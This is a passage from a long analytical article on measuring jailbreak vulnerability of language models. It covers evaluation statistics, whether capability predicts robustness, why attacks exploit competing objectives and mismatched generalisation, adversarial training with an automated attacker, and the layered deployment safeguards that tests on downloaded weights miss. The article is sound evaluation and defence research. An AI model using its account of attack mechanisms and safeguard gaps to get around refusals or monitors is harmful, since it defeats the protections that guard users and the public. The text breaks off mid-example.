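log-odds of success for model *m* on prompt *i* = μ + *u*ₘ + *v*ᵢ + *w*ₘᵢ

Here μ is the overall average, *u*ₘ is how much more or less vulnerable model *m* is than average, *v*ᵢ is how effective prompt *i* is, and *w*ₘᵢ allows a prompt to work unusually well or badly on a particular model. Treating the model as a random factor means assuming that the *u*ₘ are draws from a wider population and estimating how much that population varies. If σ²ₘ, σ²ᵢ and σ²ₘᵢ are the variances of the three terms, then with *M* models and *N* prompts the uncertainty about the average is roughly:

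variance of the estimated μ ≈ σ²ₘ/*M* + σ²ᵢ/*N* + σ²ₘᵢ/(*M* × *N*)

Adding prompts shrinks the second and third terms and leaves the first as it was. (The randomness of single responses adds noise that also shrinks with more prompts.)

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used results from 22 benchmarks to study how this kind of limit affects leaderboards of AI agents. An agent's score depends on the language model and on its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and take actions. Most of the benchmarks had been run with only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculated that, because of this, even infinitely many more tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat the models as a sample from a population too, and state explicitly that the populations sampled "delimit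 the inference". *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks with an automated judge. If a judge favours some systems over others, averaging out that bias requires more judges rather than more test items.

Hierarchical models also make better use of sparse data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes two extremes. One pools every response as though all items were alike, and the other estimates each item separately as though the others were uninformative. Hierarchical models use partial pooling, which lies between the two and pulls each estimate towards the group average, most strongly where data are scarce.

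Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, show how pooling all responses can mislead. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all responses is about 78% because there were more reasoning questions. Their hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to include both domains' scores. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and likewise finds that those ignoring the structure of the data give biased estimates and can suggest differences between models that don't exist.

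Other fields already treat small panels of language models as samples from a broader population of possible models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) does this with models from seven providers to study the scores that language models assign to texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between texts that were consistent across models.

Jailbreak studies that fit such models usually treat prompts as random but target models as fixed. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) does this, with its 363 prompts and 18 human raters as random factors, and *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* does the same with its prompts and participants. Treating the target models as fixed is right for comparing particular models by name, which is also the purpose of *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026).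 In that paper, 5 of 15 pairs of small models differed significantly on 1,497 questions, but only 3 did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

Niloy and Rahaman found significant differences between 14 of their 21 pairs of models without correcting for multiple comparisons. With the strict Bonferroni correction applied to their published rates, about nine remain significant, six of them involving Mistral-7B. The study therefore gives strong evidence that Mistral-7B was more vulnerable than each of the other six models on these prompts and under this judge. It gives much weaker evidence about models it didn't test, and treating the model as a random factor would reflect that uncertainty in a wider interval.

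A hierarchical model can't make up for testing too few language models, though. With seven, the standard deviation between them could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1.55 on the log-odds scale, so in a Bayesian analysis the researchers' prior assumptions would noticeably affect the result.

### When "no significant effect" means "too few models"

Small samples can hide real effects as easily as they can produce false ones. Niloy and Rahaman found that larger models tended to be less vulnerable, with a Spearman correlation of −0.64 (*p* = 0.12) between model size and overall ASR. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for exactly opposite to +1 for identical. Because the result was not statistically significant, the paper lists among its contributions that "model size does not predict adversarial robustness".

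The data can't support that. The usual approximation for a correlation's confidence interval converts it to another scale, where its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3). With seven models:

- The converted correlation is −0.758 and its standard error is 0.5.
- The 95% interval is −0.758 ± 0.98, or −1.738 to 0.222.
- Converted back, it runs from −0.94 to +0.22.

The approximation is crude with so few models, but it shows that the data are compatible with an almost perfect tendency for larger models to be safer, no relationship, or a weak one in the other direction. By the same approximation, a study of seven models would miss a true correlation of −0.64 about two times in three. The same correlation across ten models would have been just about significant. The abstract's wording, that size "does not significantly predict" robustness, is more accurate. The range of 3 to 14 billion parameters is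 also narrow, and size is confounded with developer and training, which larger studies can better separate.

To show that a factor makes little difference, researchers have to rule out large effects. A correlation interval that reaches −0.94 doesn't do that. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) uses equivalence tests to rule out large effects for factors such as the choice of model and the tone of the prompt. The tests check whether the data exclude effects larger than a limit set in advance, in this case a twofold change in the odds that an attack succeeds. The data did exclude them, and the paper concludes that it can rule out large effects but not necessarily smaller ones.

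Niloy and Rahaman tested defences on even fewer prompts, 20 on each of two models. One defence has the model paraphrase each prompt before answering. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded on 10 of 20 prompts without the defence and 12 of 20 with it, so paraphrasing seemed to help the attacks. If the two sets of 20 were independent, a 95% interval for the change in success rate would run from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 37.

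Both conditions actually used the same 20 prompts, which can make a comparison more precise, but not by enough here. In the most favourable case, two prompts that had failed now succeeded and none did the reverse, and a sign test on those two prompts gives *p* = 0.5. Each prompt also got only one randomly sampled response, so two runs without any defence could easily have differed by as much. Niloy and Rahaman say the difference is too small for a strong claim, but they still call it a "directional signal".

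On Llama-3.1-8B, the same defence cut successes from 9 of 20 to 1 of 20, a drop that chance would rarely produce (*p* is about 0.008). So there is some evidence that the defence did more on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral-7B, and almost none that it made Mistral-7B worse. But these tests relied on the keyword rule, which mistook many of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals for successes. Niloy and Rahaman picked the two models for their high success rates, but under the main judge Llama-3.1-8B has one of the lowest.

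### What zero successes rule out

On Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 50 direct requests or 50 instruction overrides succeeded. Gemma2-9B and Llama-3-8B also refused every direct request. A result of 0 out of 50 doesn't show that an attack never works, though the most common formula for a confidence interval can make it look that way. Its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0 when the measured rate is 0, so the interval has no width.

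Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, criticise this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem and needs a large sample. In their simulations, its 95% intervals were too narrow even with 100 questions, containing the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which keep a sensible width when the measured rate is zero. They also found that the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, does poorly on small samples. Arawjo warns against using it for tests with fewer than 100 items.

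For zero successes the limit follows from the chance that all *n* independent attempts fail, (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failures | One-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

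So an attack that succeeds on 0 of 50 prompts could still work more than once in every 20 attempts. (A two-sided Wilson interval would put the limit at about 7%, because it leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one.) The table also shows how many attempts it takes to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare success at least once. If an attack works 1% of the time, it takes 299 attempts, about six times the number of prompts that Niloy and Rahaman used for each attack family.

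If each of 50 prompts has a 1% chance of success per response, a study that samples one response per prompt will produce no successes about 61% of the time. But an attacker who tried each prompt 100 times would succeed with most of them.

The bound applies only to the model that produced the zeros. If Niloy and Rahaman had tested only the four models that refused every direct request, they would have had 0 successes in 200 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% if the attempts are independent. But Mistral-7B complied with 46% of the same requests.

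The same formula applies when counting models instead of attempts. Obfuscation succeeded at least some of the time on all seven models, so the upper bound on the share of models of this kind on which it never succeeds is 35%.

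## Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

A prediction interval from seven small models doesn't extend to frontier systems. But if attack success rates fell steadily as models became larger or more capable, researchers might be able to extrapolate that trend to models they hadn't tested. Several studies have looked for such a trend. Some compare models by size and others by capability, measured by scores on standard tests. Size and capability are only loosely related, as the earlier comparison of old and new models showed.

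### Size with and without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) describe *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* as the first large public study of how robustness changes with scale. They turned models from two open-weight families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers that decided, for example, whether an email was spam or a film review was positive. These classifiers had no safety training. The main attack added an optimised string of characters to the text, and it succeeded if it changed a classifier's answer from right to wrong.

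Without safety training, larger models were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, almost every time, and the 12-billion-parameter one less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Results for Qwen2.5 were just as inconsistent.

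These results are mostly of historical interest because fooling a spam filter isn't a jailbreak. The same study included one jailbreak test, on Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which did have safety training. Their robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think safety training explains why this result differs from the others, because in their other experiments larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist an attack (though more computing power overall). If they are right, larger models get more out of safety training, and the trend depends on how much each model receives. The test covered only one model family, up to 14 billion parameters, so it can't show whether the trend continues in larger models.

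### Different attacks, opposite trends

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* covers 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model received 70 harmful questions, both directly and through a range of attacks. The Spearman correlation between model size and average attack success rate was +0.11, which is not significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.51 after correction for multiple tests).

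That average conceals trends that run in opposite directions. They are easiest to see within one family, such as Qwen3, where the study also tested a 14-billion-parameter model for comparison:

| Qwen3 model | Direct requests | Elaborate-template attack | Average of all 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 35.7% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 60.0% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 22.9% | 70.0% | 40.5% |
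| 14 billion | 20.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

The larger models refused more of the direct requests, whose success rate fell from 35.7% to 20.0%, although with 70 questions this drop is only just larger than chance would explain. An attack that wraps the request in a long, elaborate template succeeded far more often as the models grew, rising from 29 of the 70 questions to 67, but the average hardly reflects either change.

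Across all 59 models, larger models were more vulnerable to two elaborate-template attacks (correlations of +0.44 and +0.50 between size and attack success). More capable models, as measured by a test of general knowledge, complied with fewer direct requests (−0.71) but were more vulnerable to the second template attack (+0.55) and to an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation (+0.54). The *p*-values probably overstate the certainty of these trends, since seven of the 59 models are versions of TinyLlama, but the contrast is large. Testing only direct requests would therefore suggest that capability protects a model, even though the results for these three attacks suggest the reverse.

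Training often mattered more than size. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning a model on examples of good responses, and some then add a second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses. In three pairs of models of the same size, the version with the extra stage was more vulnerable:

| Model | Average ASR, first stage only | Average ASR, with DPO |
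|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM, 2 billion | 41.7% | 60.5% |
| H2O-Danube, 1.8 billion | 53.3% | 62.7% |
| H2O-Danube2, 1.8 billion | 55.7% | 62.7% |

The paper tentatively attributes this to preference data that rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusals. If so, the problem is the data, not DPO itself. ASRs also varied with the training data among models trained on a larger model's output. One 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 had an average ASR of 28.9%. Two others of the same size, whose training data included explicit reasoning about safety, averaged 6.7% and 1.6%, lower than any of the 59 models in the main comparison. Published models can differ in ways their developers don't disclose, so these comparisons can't prove that the data caused the difference, but they do show that very small models can have very low ASRs.

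### Up to a trillion parameters

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, looked for a trend among much larger models. In the TEMPEST attack, a second model converses with the target, adapting to its replies and trying several approaches at once. Young used it to make 100 harmful requests to each of ten models. Young calls them frontier models, but none is a flagship closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

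| Model | Parameters (billions) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 12B | 12 | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 73% |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 | 55% |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 99% |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 | 96% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 97% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,000 | 42% |

Young reports a correlation of −0.12 between size and ASR and concludes that size does not predict robustness. The paper describes this figure both as a correlation across nine models, excluding Kimi K2 Thinking, and as a Spearman correlation across all ten. The rates in the table give about −0.08 for the ten, which is close. For the nine they give about +0.49, or +0.24 with size on a logarithmic scale, so −0.12 can't be right for those. Including Kimi K2 Thinking is enough to change the sign of the correlation.

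With so few models, the exact figure matters little. The 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to +0.55, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible. Niloy and Rahaman's study of seven models also has a wide interval.

Six of the ten models also score between 96% and 100%, too close together for ASR to be a useful comparison. But the attack took much more effort on some of them than on others. To get through the 100 requests, it needed 115 responses from Mistral Large 3 and 3,318 from Cogito 2.1. If the attack had been limited to one or two responses per request, these two models would have had very different ASRs.

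The widest gap is between two models of the same size. Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 55 points lower than the standard Kimi K2. Young treats them as one model in two modes, although any difference in their training would also contribute to the gap. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the results and was one of the targets, which makes the exact rates somewhat less reliable. In a sample of 500 conversations, a second judge agreed with DeepSeek's verdicts 78.8% of the time.

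### When a weak model doesn't understand the attack

Some attacks disguise a request by encoding it, translating it or burying it in complicated instructions. For such an attack to work, the model has to understand what it is being asked, be able to do it, and then not refuse. Let *c* be the chance that the model understands the disguised request and can carry it out, and *r* the chance that it refuses once it has understood. Then:

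P(success) = *c* × (1 − *r*)

Three hypothetical models show what this can do to a trend:

| Model | *c* | *r* | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Large | 100% | 92% | 8% |

Jailbreaks succeed equally often on the small and large models, but for opposite reasons. Testing only the small and medium models would suggest that the large one is very vulnerable, or, if only the small and large ones were tested, that size makes no difference.

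In the study of 59 small models, the two MobiLlama models complied with 53% and 64% of direct harmful requests, but the multi-turn attack succeeded on only 1% and 9%. Good safety training is unlikely to explain that resistance, since the models answered most harmful questions when simply asked. To check, the researchers had another model score how relevant each response was to the harmful request. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks best gave the least relevant responses, which suggests that they had lost track of the request. Attack success can also change abruptly with model size. An elaborate-template attack never succeeded on the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, but it succeeded on 93% of questions on the 1-billion-parameter version.

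Requests in languages with little training data also rarely worked on the small models, which mostly couldn't understand them. Larger models are known to be vulnerable to such requests. A low success rate for this kind of attack on a weak model is therefore no evidence that a stronger model would resist it. Before treating a low rate as a sign of robustness, researchers would need to check that the model can do a harmless task when the request is written in the same way.

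### Why capability can outrun safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, suggest why *c* might rise faster than *r*. A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, from an enormous variety of text. Safety training uses far less data and covers far fewer kinds of input. A model may therefore be able to follow an encoded request even though its safety training never included one. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea and proposes that disguises a model can resist individually may get past its safety training when combined.

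The other failure they describe is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attack can make these aims conflict, so that the model can't refuse without breaking an otherwise harmless instruction.

Wei and colleagues used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which were among the best models of early 2023. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested. In control tests on GPT-4, they changed only the part of a prompt meant to make the objectives conflict, and the attack stopped working. This supports competing objectives as an explanation of those attacks. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less direct, because the researchers had no access to the safety training data and had to infer what it left out.

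They argue that making models larger won't remove competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what developers train the model to do. They also argue that larger models could have worse mismatched generalisation, because they understand more kinds of input that their safety training doesn't cover. This second claim assumes that safety training stays narrow. If a developer extends it as fast as the model's abilities grow, *r* can keep up with *c*.

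In a later test, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025, *Turning Logic Against Itself*) found that an existing attack never succeeded on three small open-weight models but succeeded on 56% to 90% of requests to GPT-4o, depending on which of three sets of 50 requests they used. On a fourth small model it succeeded 16% to 28% of the time, so the choice of small model mattered too. The rates alone don't show whether the first three models misunderstood the attack or understood it and refused. Either way, someone who tested only those three would have dismissed an attack that worked on most requests to a much stronger model.

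### Two large studies that seem to disagree

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that capability protects models from jailbreaks. The researchers had language models attack other language models in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 29 targets ranged from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to closed models such as OpenAI's o3. The attackers were open-weight models whose safety training the researchers had removed so that the models would take part. Each attacker used up to four methods that imitate human persuasion and trial and error, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

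More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The strongest attacker scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The highest attack success rate against each target fell gradually with target capability below that score and steeply above it. A curve fitted to these rates accounted for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83).

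Panfilov and colleagues therefore relate success to the capability gap, the difference between the attacker's and the target's test scores on the log-odds scale. Their median line across targets is:

log-odds of ASR = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

For an attacker that scores 62%, the line gives these rates:

| Target's score | Gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.89 | 68% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 85% | −1.25 | 5% |

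These predictions are for a typical target, but the three Llama 2 models and the smallest Llama 3 model were much more robust than their scores would suggest. The R² of 0.83 excludes all four. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the developer gave these models unusually intensive refusal training, which would fit the results for small models. Excluding the points that fit worst makes the relationship look tighter than it was.

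The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by contrast, finds "minimal correlation" (R² = 0.097) between models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and their resistance to attacks that people had devised in a public competition. The report covers models released up to October 2025.

An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a weak correlation, about 0.31 in magnitude. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the joint paper that describes the method, reports results from running the competition attacks on 19 models. It acknowledges a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and vulnerability but gives it little weight because of individual cases. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differed greatly in robustness, while GPT-4.5 is much more capable than GPT-4o without being correspondingly harder to attack. If the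 R² comes from the same 19 models, the 95% interval for the correlation between capability and attack success runs from about −0.67 to +0.17. That is compatible with a fairly strong protective effect, but hardly with one as strong as the curve in the other study, whose R² of 0.83 would correspond to a correlation of about −0.91.

### How both results could be right

The two studies used different attackers. Every closed model Panfilov and colleagues tested was more capable than the best attacker, so a low attack success rate partly reflects a shortage of strong attackers. The competition attacks came from people, whom Panfilov and colleagues put at 89.8% on the same test. Stronger attackers can't explain the whole difference, because even for an attacker at that level, the median line predicts that the attack success rate will fall from about 82% on a target that scores 70% to about 49% on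 one that scores 85%.

How each study obtained its attacks probably matters more. In the study of 600 pairings, each attacker had to find a working attack on each target from scratch. The joint paper used a fixed set of attacks that had already succeeded in the competition, with up to five for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. The set therefore included about as many attacks that had beaten the most robust models as had beaten the weakest. If capability mainly makes successful attacks harder to find, a test that starts with successful attacks will miss much of the benefit.

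The attacks also had different aims. Panfilov and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from chat models. Competition participants tried to make AI agents break the rules they had been given, often by hiding instructions in the documents or web pages the agents read. There is no strong reason to expect capability to protect equally against answering harmful questions and following hidden instructions.

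Another possible explanation is a narrower range of targets, since a trend is harder to see among models that are all fairly capable. With the same trend and scatter, the spread in capability would have to shrink to about a seventh for R² to fall from 0.83 to 0.097. The competition's models ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to o3, so a narrower range probably explains only part of the difference.

Where more capable models are harder to jailbreak, the reason may be safety work rather than capability itself. The most capable targets in the study of 600 pairings were all closed models from large companies, which may also have put more work into safety. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that robustness depends mostly on this work. Even if capability has little effect of its own, it will predict robustness in sets of models where the more capable ones also received more safety work, but not in other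 sets. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same safety training and then run the attacks afresh on each. The Qwen2.5 comparison by Howe and colleagues comes closest, but it stops at 14 billion parameters and the developer hasn't fully disclosed the training.

The pairings show that an ASR depends partly on the attacker. Many jailbreak papers use a small open-weight model to write their attacks, so a low success rate on a frontier system may reflect that model's weakness as much as the system's robustness. The rate can also become outdated when stronger attackers are released, even if the target doesn't change. On the median line, a target that scores 85% has a predicted ASR of 5% against an attacker that scores 62%. Once someone releases an open-weight model that matches the target's score, the predicted ASR with that model as the attacker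 is 31%.

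## What differs in safety training and in deployment?

The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the variation in robustness between models to the work their developers put into safety. Some of that work changes a model's parameters, so anyone who downloads the model gets those changes. The rest goes into safeguards that run on the developer's servers, which tests on downloaded weights can't measure. Mid-tier open-weight models usually differ from frontier systems in both kinds of safety work.

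### How a model learns to refuse

A newly pretrained model has no habit of refusing. It continues whatever text it gets, and a likely continuation of a question is an answer. Developers usually begin to change this with supervised fine-tuning. They collect requests with good responses, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the parameters to make those responses more likely. In mathematical terms, training minimises:

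loss = −Σ ln P(next word | request and response so far)

The sum runs over every token (word fragment) in the example responses. For the museum's quiz assistant, an example might pair "What's the answer to today's riddle?" with a polite refusal. The assistant would learn to refuse that question and others like it, but it might still give the answer to a visitor who asks in a way that none of the examples covered. Wei and colleagues call this problem mismatched generalisation.

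In preference training, the model learns from pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as better. The usual assumption is that each response has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 88%. A developer can fit a reward model to the raters' choices and then train the main model to produce high-scoring responses. DPO skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs of responses that raters compared.

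With preference pairs, the museum could teach its assistant to refuse rather than give a hint that reveals the riddle's answer, but still to tell visitors when the museum closes. What it learns depends on which responses the raters preferred, which may be why some small models became more vulnerable after DPO.

According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), developers combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to malicious requests, so nobody has to write ideal ones in advance. A grader scores the responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

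A developer can also train a reasoning model to apply a written policy. In OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, the training examples include reasoning that applies the policy to the request, and a grader later checks the model's own responses against the same policy. With this training, the museum's assistant would learn the rule behind the refusals and could work out that giving a visitor a word that rhymes with the answer also breaks it. This should help with unfamiliar requests if the model recognises that the rule applies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar training for the company's flagship model, which learned its rules of behaviour from a large and varied set of examples.

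A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so developers also track unnecessary refusals. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It handled 97.8% of harmless requests without refusing, down slightly from 98.9%. A jailbreak paper that reports only the ASR can't show whether a model became safer or just more likely to refuse any request.

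OpenAI also trains its models to give "safe completions", which leave out the harmful part of an answer but still include safe help where possible. A judge that looks for refusal phrases could count many of these as successful jailbreaks, so it may overstate the attack success rate more for such a model than for an older one that refuses with a stock phrase.

### Training against an automated attacker

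The methods so far are only as good as the requests in the training data. In adversarial training, developers add attacks that try to make the model fail. Human red-teamers, the testers who play the attacker, can write only so many of these, and Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can quickly learn to resist the patterns in a small set while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Their solution is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models trained to resist it. One round of this training works as follows:

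1. The system chooses a task, a defending model and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data. It also chooses one place, such as a web page the defender will read, where a real attacker could plausibly insert text.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules of the exercise, and GPT-Red gets no reward for those.
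4. The defender carries out its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the original task.
5. Training updates both models on the results.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find new ones. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack, so the researchers used many defenders. Training against attackers that learn, as GPT-Red does, produced the most robust defenders when compared with training against attackers that did not learn.

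Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run ever documented, but they give the amount only relative to OpenAI's other runs, so outsiders cannot compare it directly with other developers' runs. OpenAI had been using attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its production models since GPT-5.2.

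The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on entire types of task left out of training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out set, and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red made new attacks on each model in a copy of a public competition, its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% on GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

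Most of these results concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, or a user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red had less training on the attacks that most jailbreak papers study, where a user tries to get harmful content out of a chat model. So although the paper shows how much effort a frontier developer now puts into adversarial training, it is weak evidence about how often a frontier model gives harmful answers.

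OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has more direct evidence. On the company's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so the ASR fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. Some of that drop may come from how OpenAI chose the prompts. For the fixed set of jailbreaks in the system card, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and it says it therefore expected those models to do badly. If it built the cyber tests the same way, attacks developed separately against each model would probably show a smaller difference. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps check whether Astra had merely learned to resist one attacker's style, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

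Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on 1,810 prompt injections from its public competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Astra ran with safeguards on in this test, so training may not explain the whole improvement.

### What developers disclose about training

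Developers of mid-tier models also use supervised fine-tuning and preference training, but they don't always disclose what the training involved, as the earlier comparisons of DPO models and Qwen2.5 showed.

If Wallace and colleagues are right about the size of their run, no mid-tier developer has documented adversarial training on the same scale. A mid-tier developer could have done such training without publishing it, and a small model may need much less of it. Some very small models had low attack success rates after training on reasoning about safety, so a mid-tier model isn't necessarily easy to jailbreak.

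Frontier developers disclose little more about how much safety data they use. OpenAI describes Astra's biological safety data as a mixture of real, synthetic and partly synthetic examples, but doesn't say how many there are. It keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal, in part because the details could help attackers. Researchers can plot ASR against model size or scores on a capability test, but they have no comparable measure of safety training, so they can't correct a mid-tier result for the difference in training, even when they know the difference is large.

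### What surrounds a deployed model

Of these protections, only safety training comes with downloaded weights, and the person who downloads them can remove it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can remove it cheaply. Closed systems have other protections, and Astra, for example, uses several of them together.

A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about OpenAI's policy decides whether the response is too dangerous, and blocks it if so. Most conversations need only the cheap check, but the slower model never sees a conversation that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier misses 3% of harmful exchanges and the slower model wrongly passes 2% of those it receives. The two stages together would then let through:

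1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.9%

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as it responds. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it. This presumably helps because disguised wording can fool a filter that processes only the text, but the model still has to work out what the request means before it can answer. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activity patterns differ between models.

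Accounts that repeatedly trigger the monitors may face further review, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Two people who send the same prompt to the same model can therefore get different responses.

Vetted users may also get access that others don't. On a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a software flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% under OpenAI's programme for approved security professionals. Access conditions can therefore greatly change what a frontier system does, even without a jailbreak.

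When someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer of a closed system can change the safeguards for every user. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock for this, and reruns old attacks on new models to check that the attacks still fail. An ASR for a deployed system therefore reflects its safeguards on the date of the test. Nobody can update the safeguards for every user of an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control the copies people have already downloaded.

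| Safeguard | What it does | Why a test on downloaded weights misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Screen requests and responses | The researcher runs the model without them |
| Activation classifiers | Monitor the model's internal activity | They are separate from the model's weights |
| Account enforcement | Restricts or bans suspicious users | The researcher needs no account and can keep trying |
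| Patching | Blocks attacks after someone finds them | The downloaded copy stays the same |

Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses several safeguards. One of its risk reports lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty programme and rapid response among the protections for one group of its models. Other Anthropic models have a lower level of protection, so there is no single set of Anthropic safeguards to which a jailbreak result could transfer.

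A researcher could add a publicly available filter to a downloaded model, but the test would then measure that filter. Tests on frontier models don't always include the safeguards either. OpenAI ran its fixed and multi-turn jailbreak tests on Astra without the production safeguards, and notes that these tests measure only "one layer of robustness". Such tests are the closest frontier equivalent to tests on downloaded weights, and neither kind measures how often attacks succeed against the full product.

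### What two imperfect layers add up to

Suppose 30% of attacks get past the model's own refusals and 5% get past a filter. The share that gets past both is:

P(passes both) = P(passes model) × P(passes filter, given that it passes the model)

If the two layers fail independently, the second factor is 5% and the result is 30% × 5% = 1.5%. But if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model, the result is 5%, and the model's refusals add nothing to the filter. In the opposite case, where the model refuses every attack that the filter misses, nothing gets through:

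| Of the attacks that pass the model, share that also pass the filter | Share of all attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% (independent layers) | 1.5% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 16.7% (complete overlap) | 5% |

Researchers therefore can't calculate the combined rate from the two separate rates. To measure it, they have to run the filter on the attacks that got past the model rather than on a general set of harmful prompts.

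Independence is unlikely when some attackers are more skilled than others. In the next example, 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are skilled, and the layers fail independently within each group:
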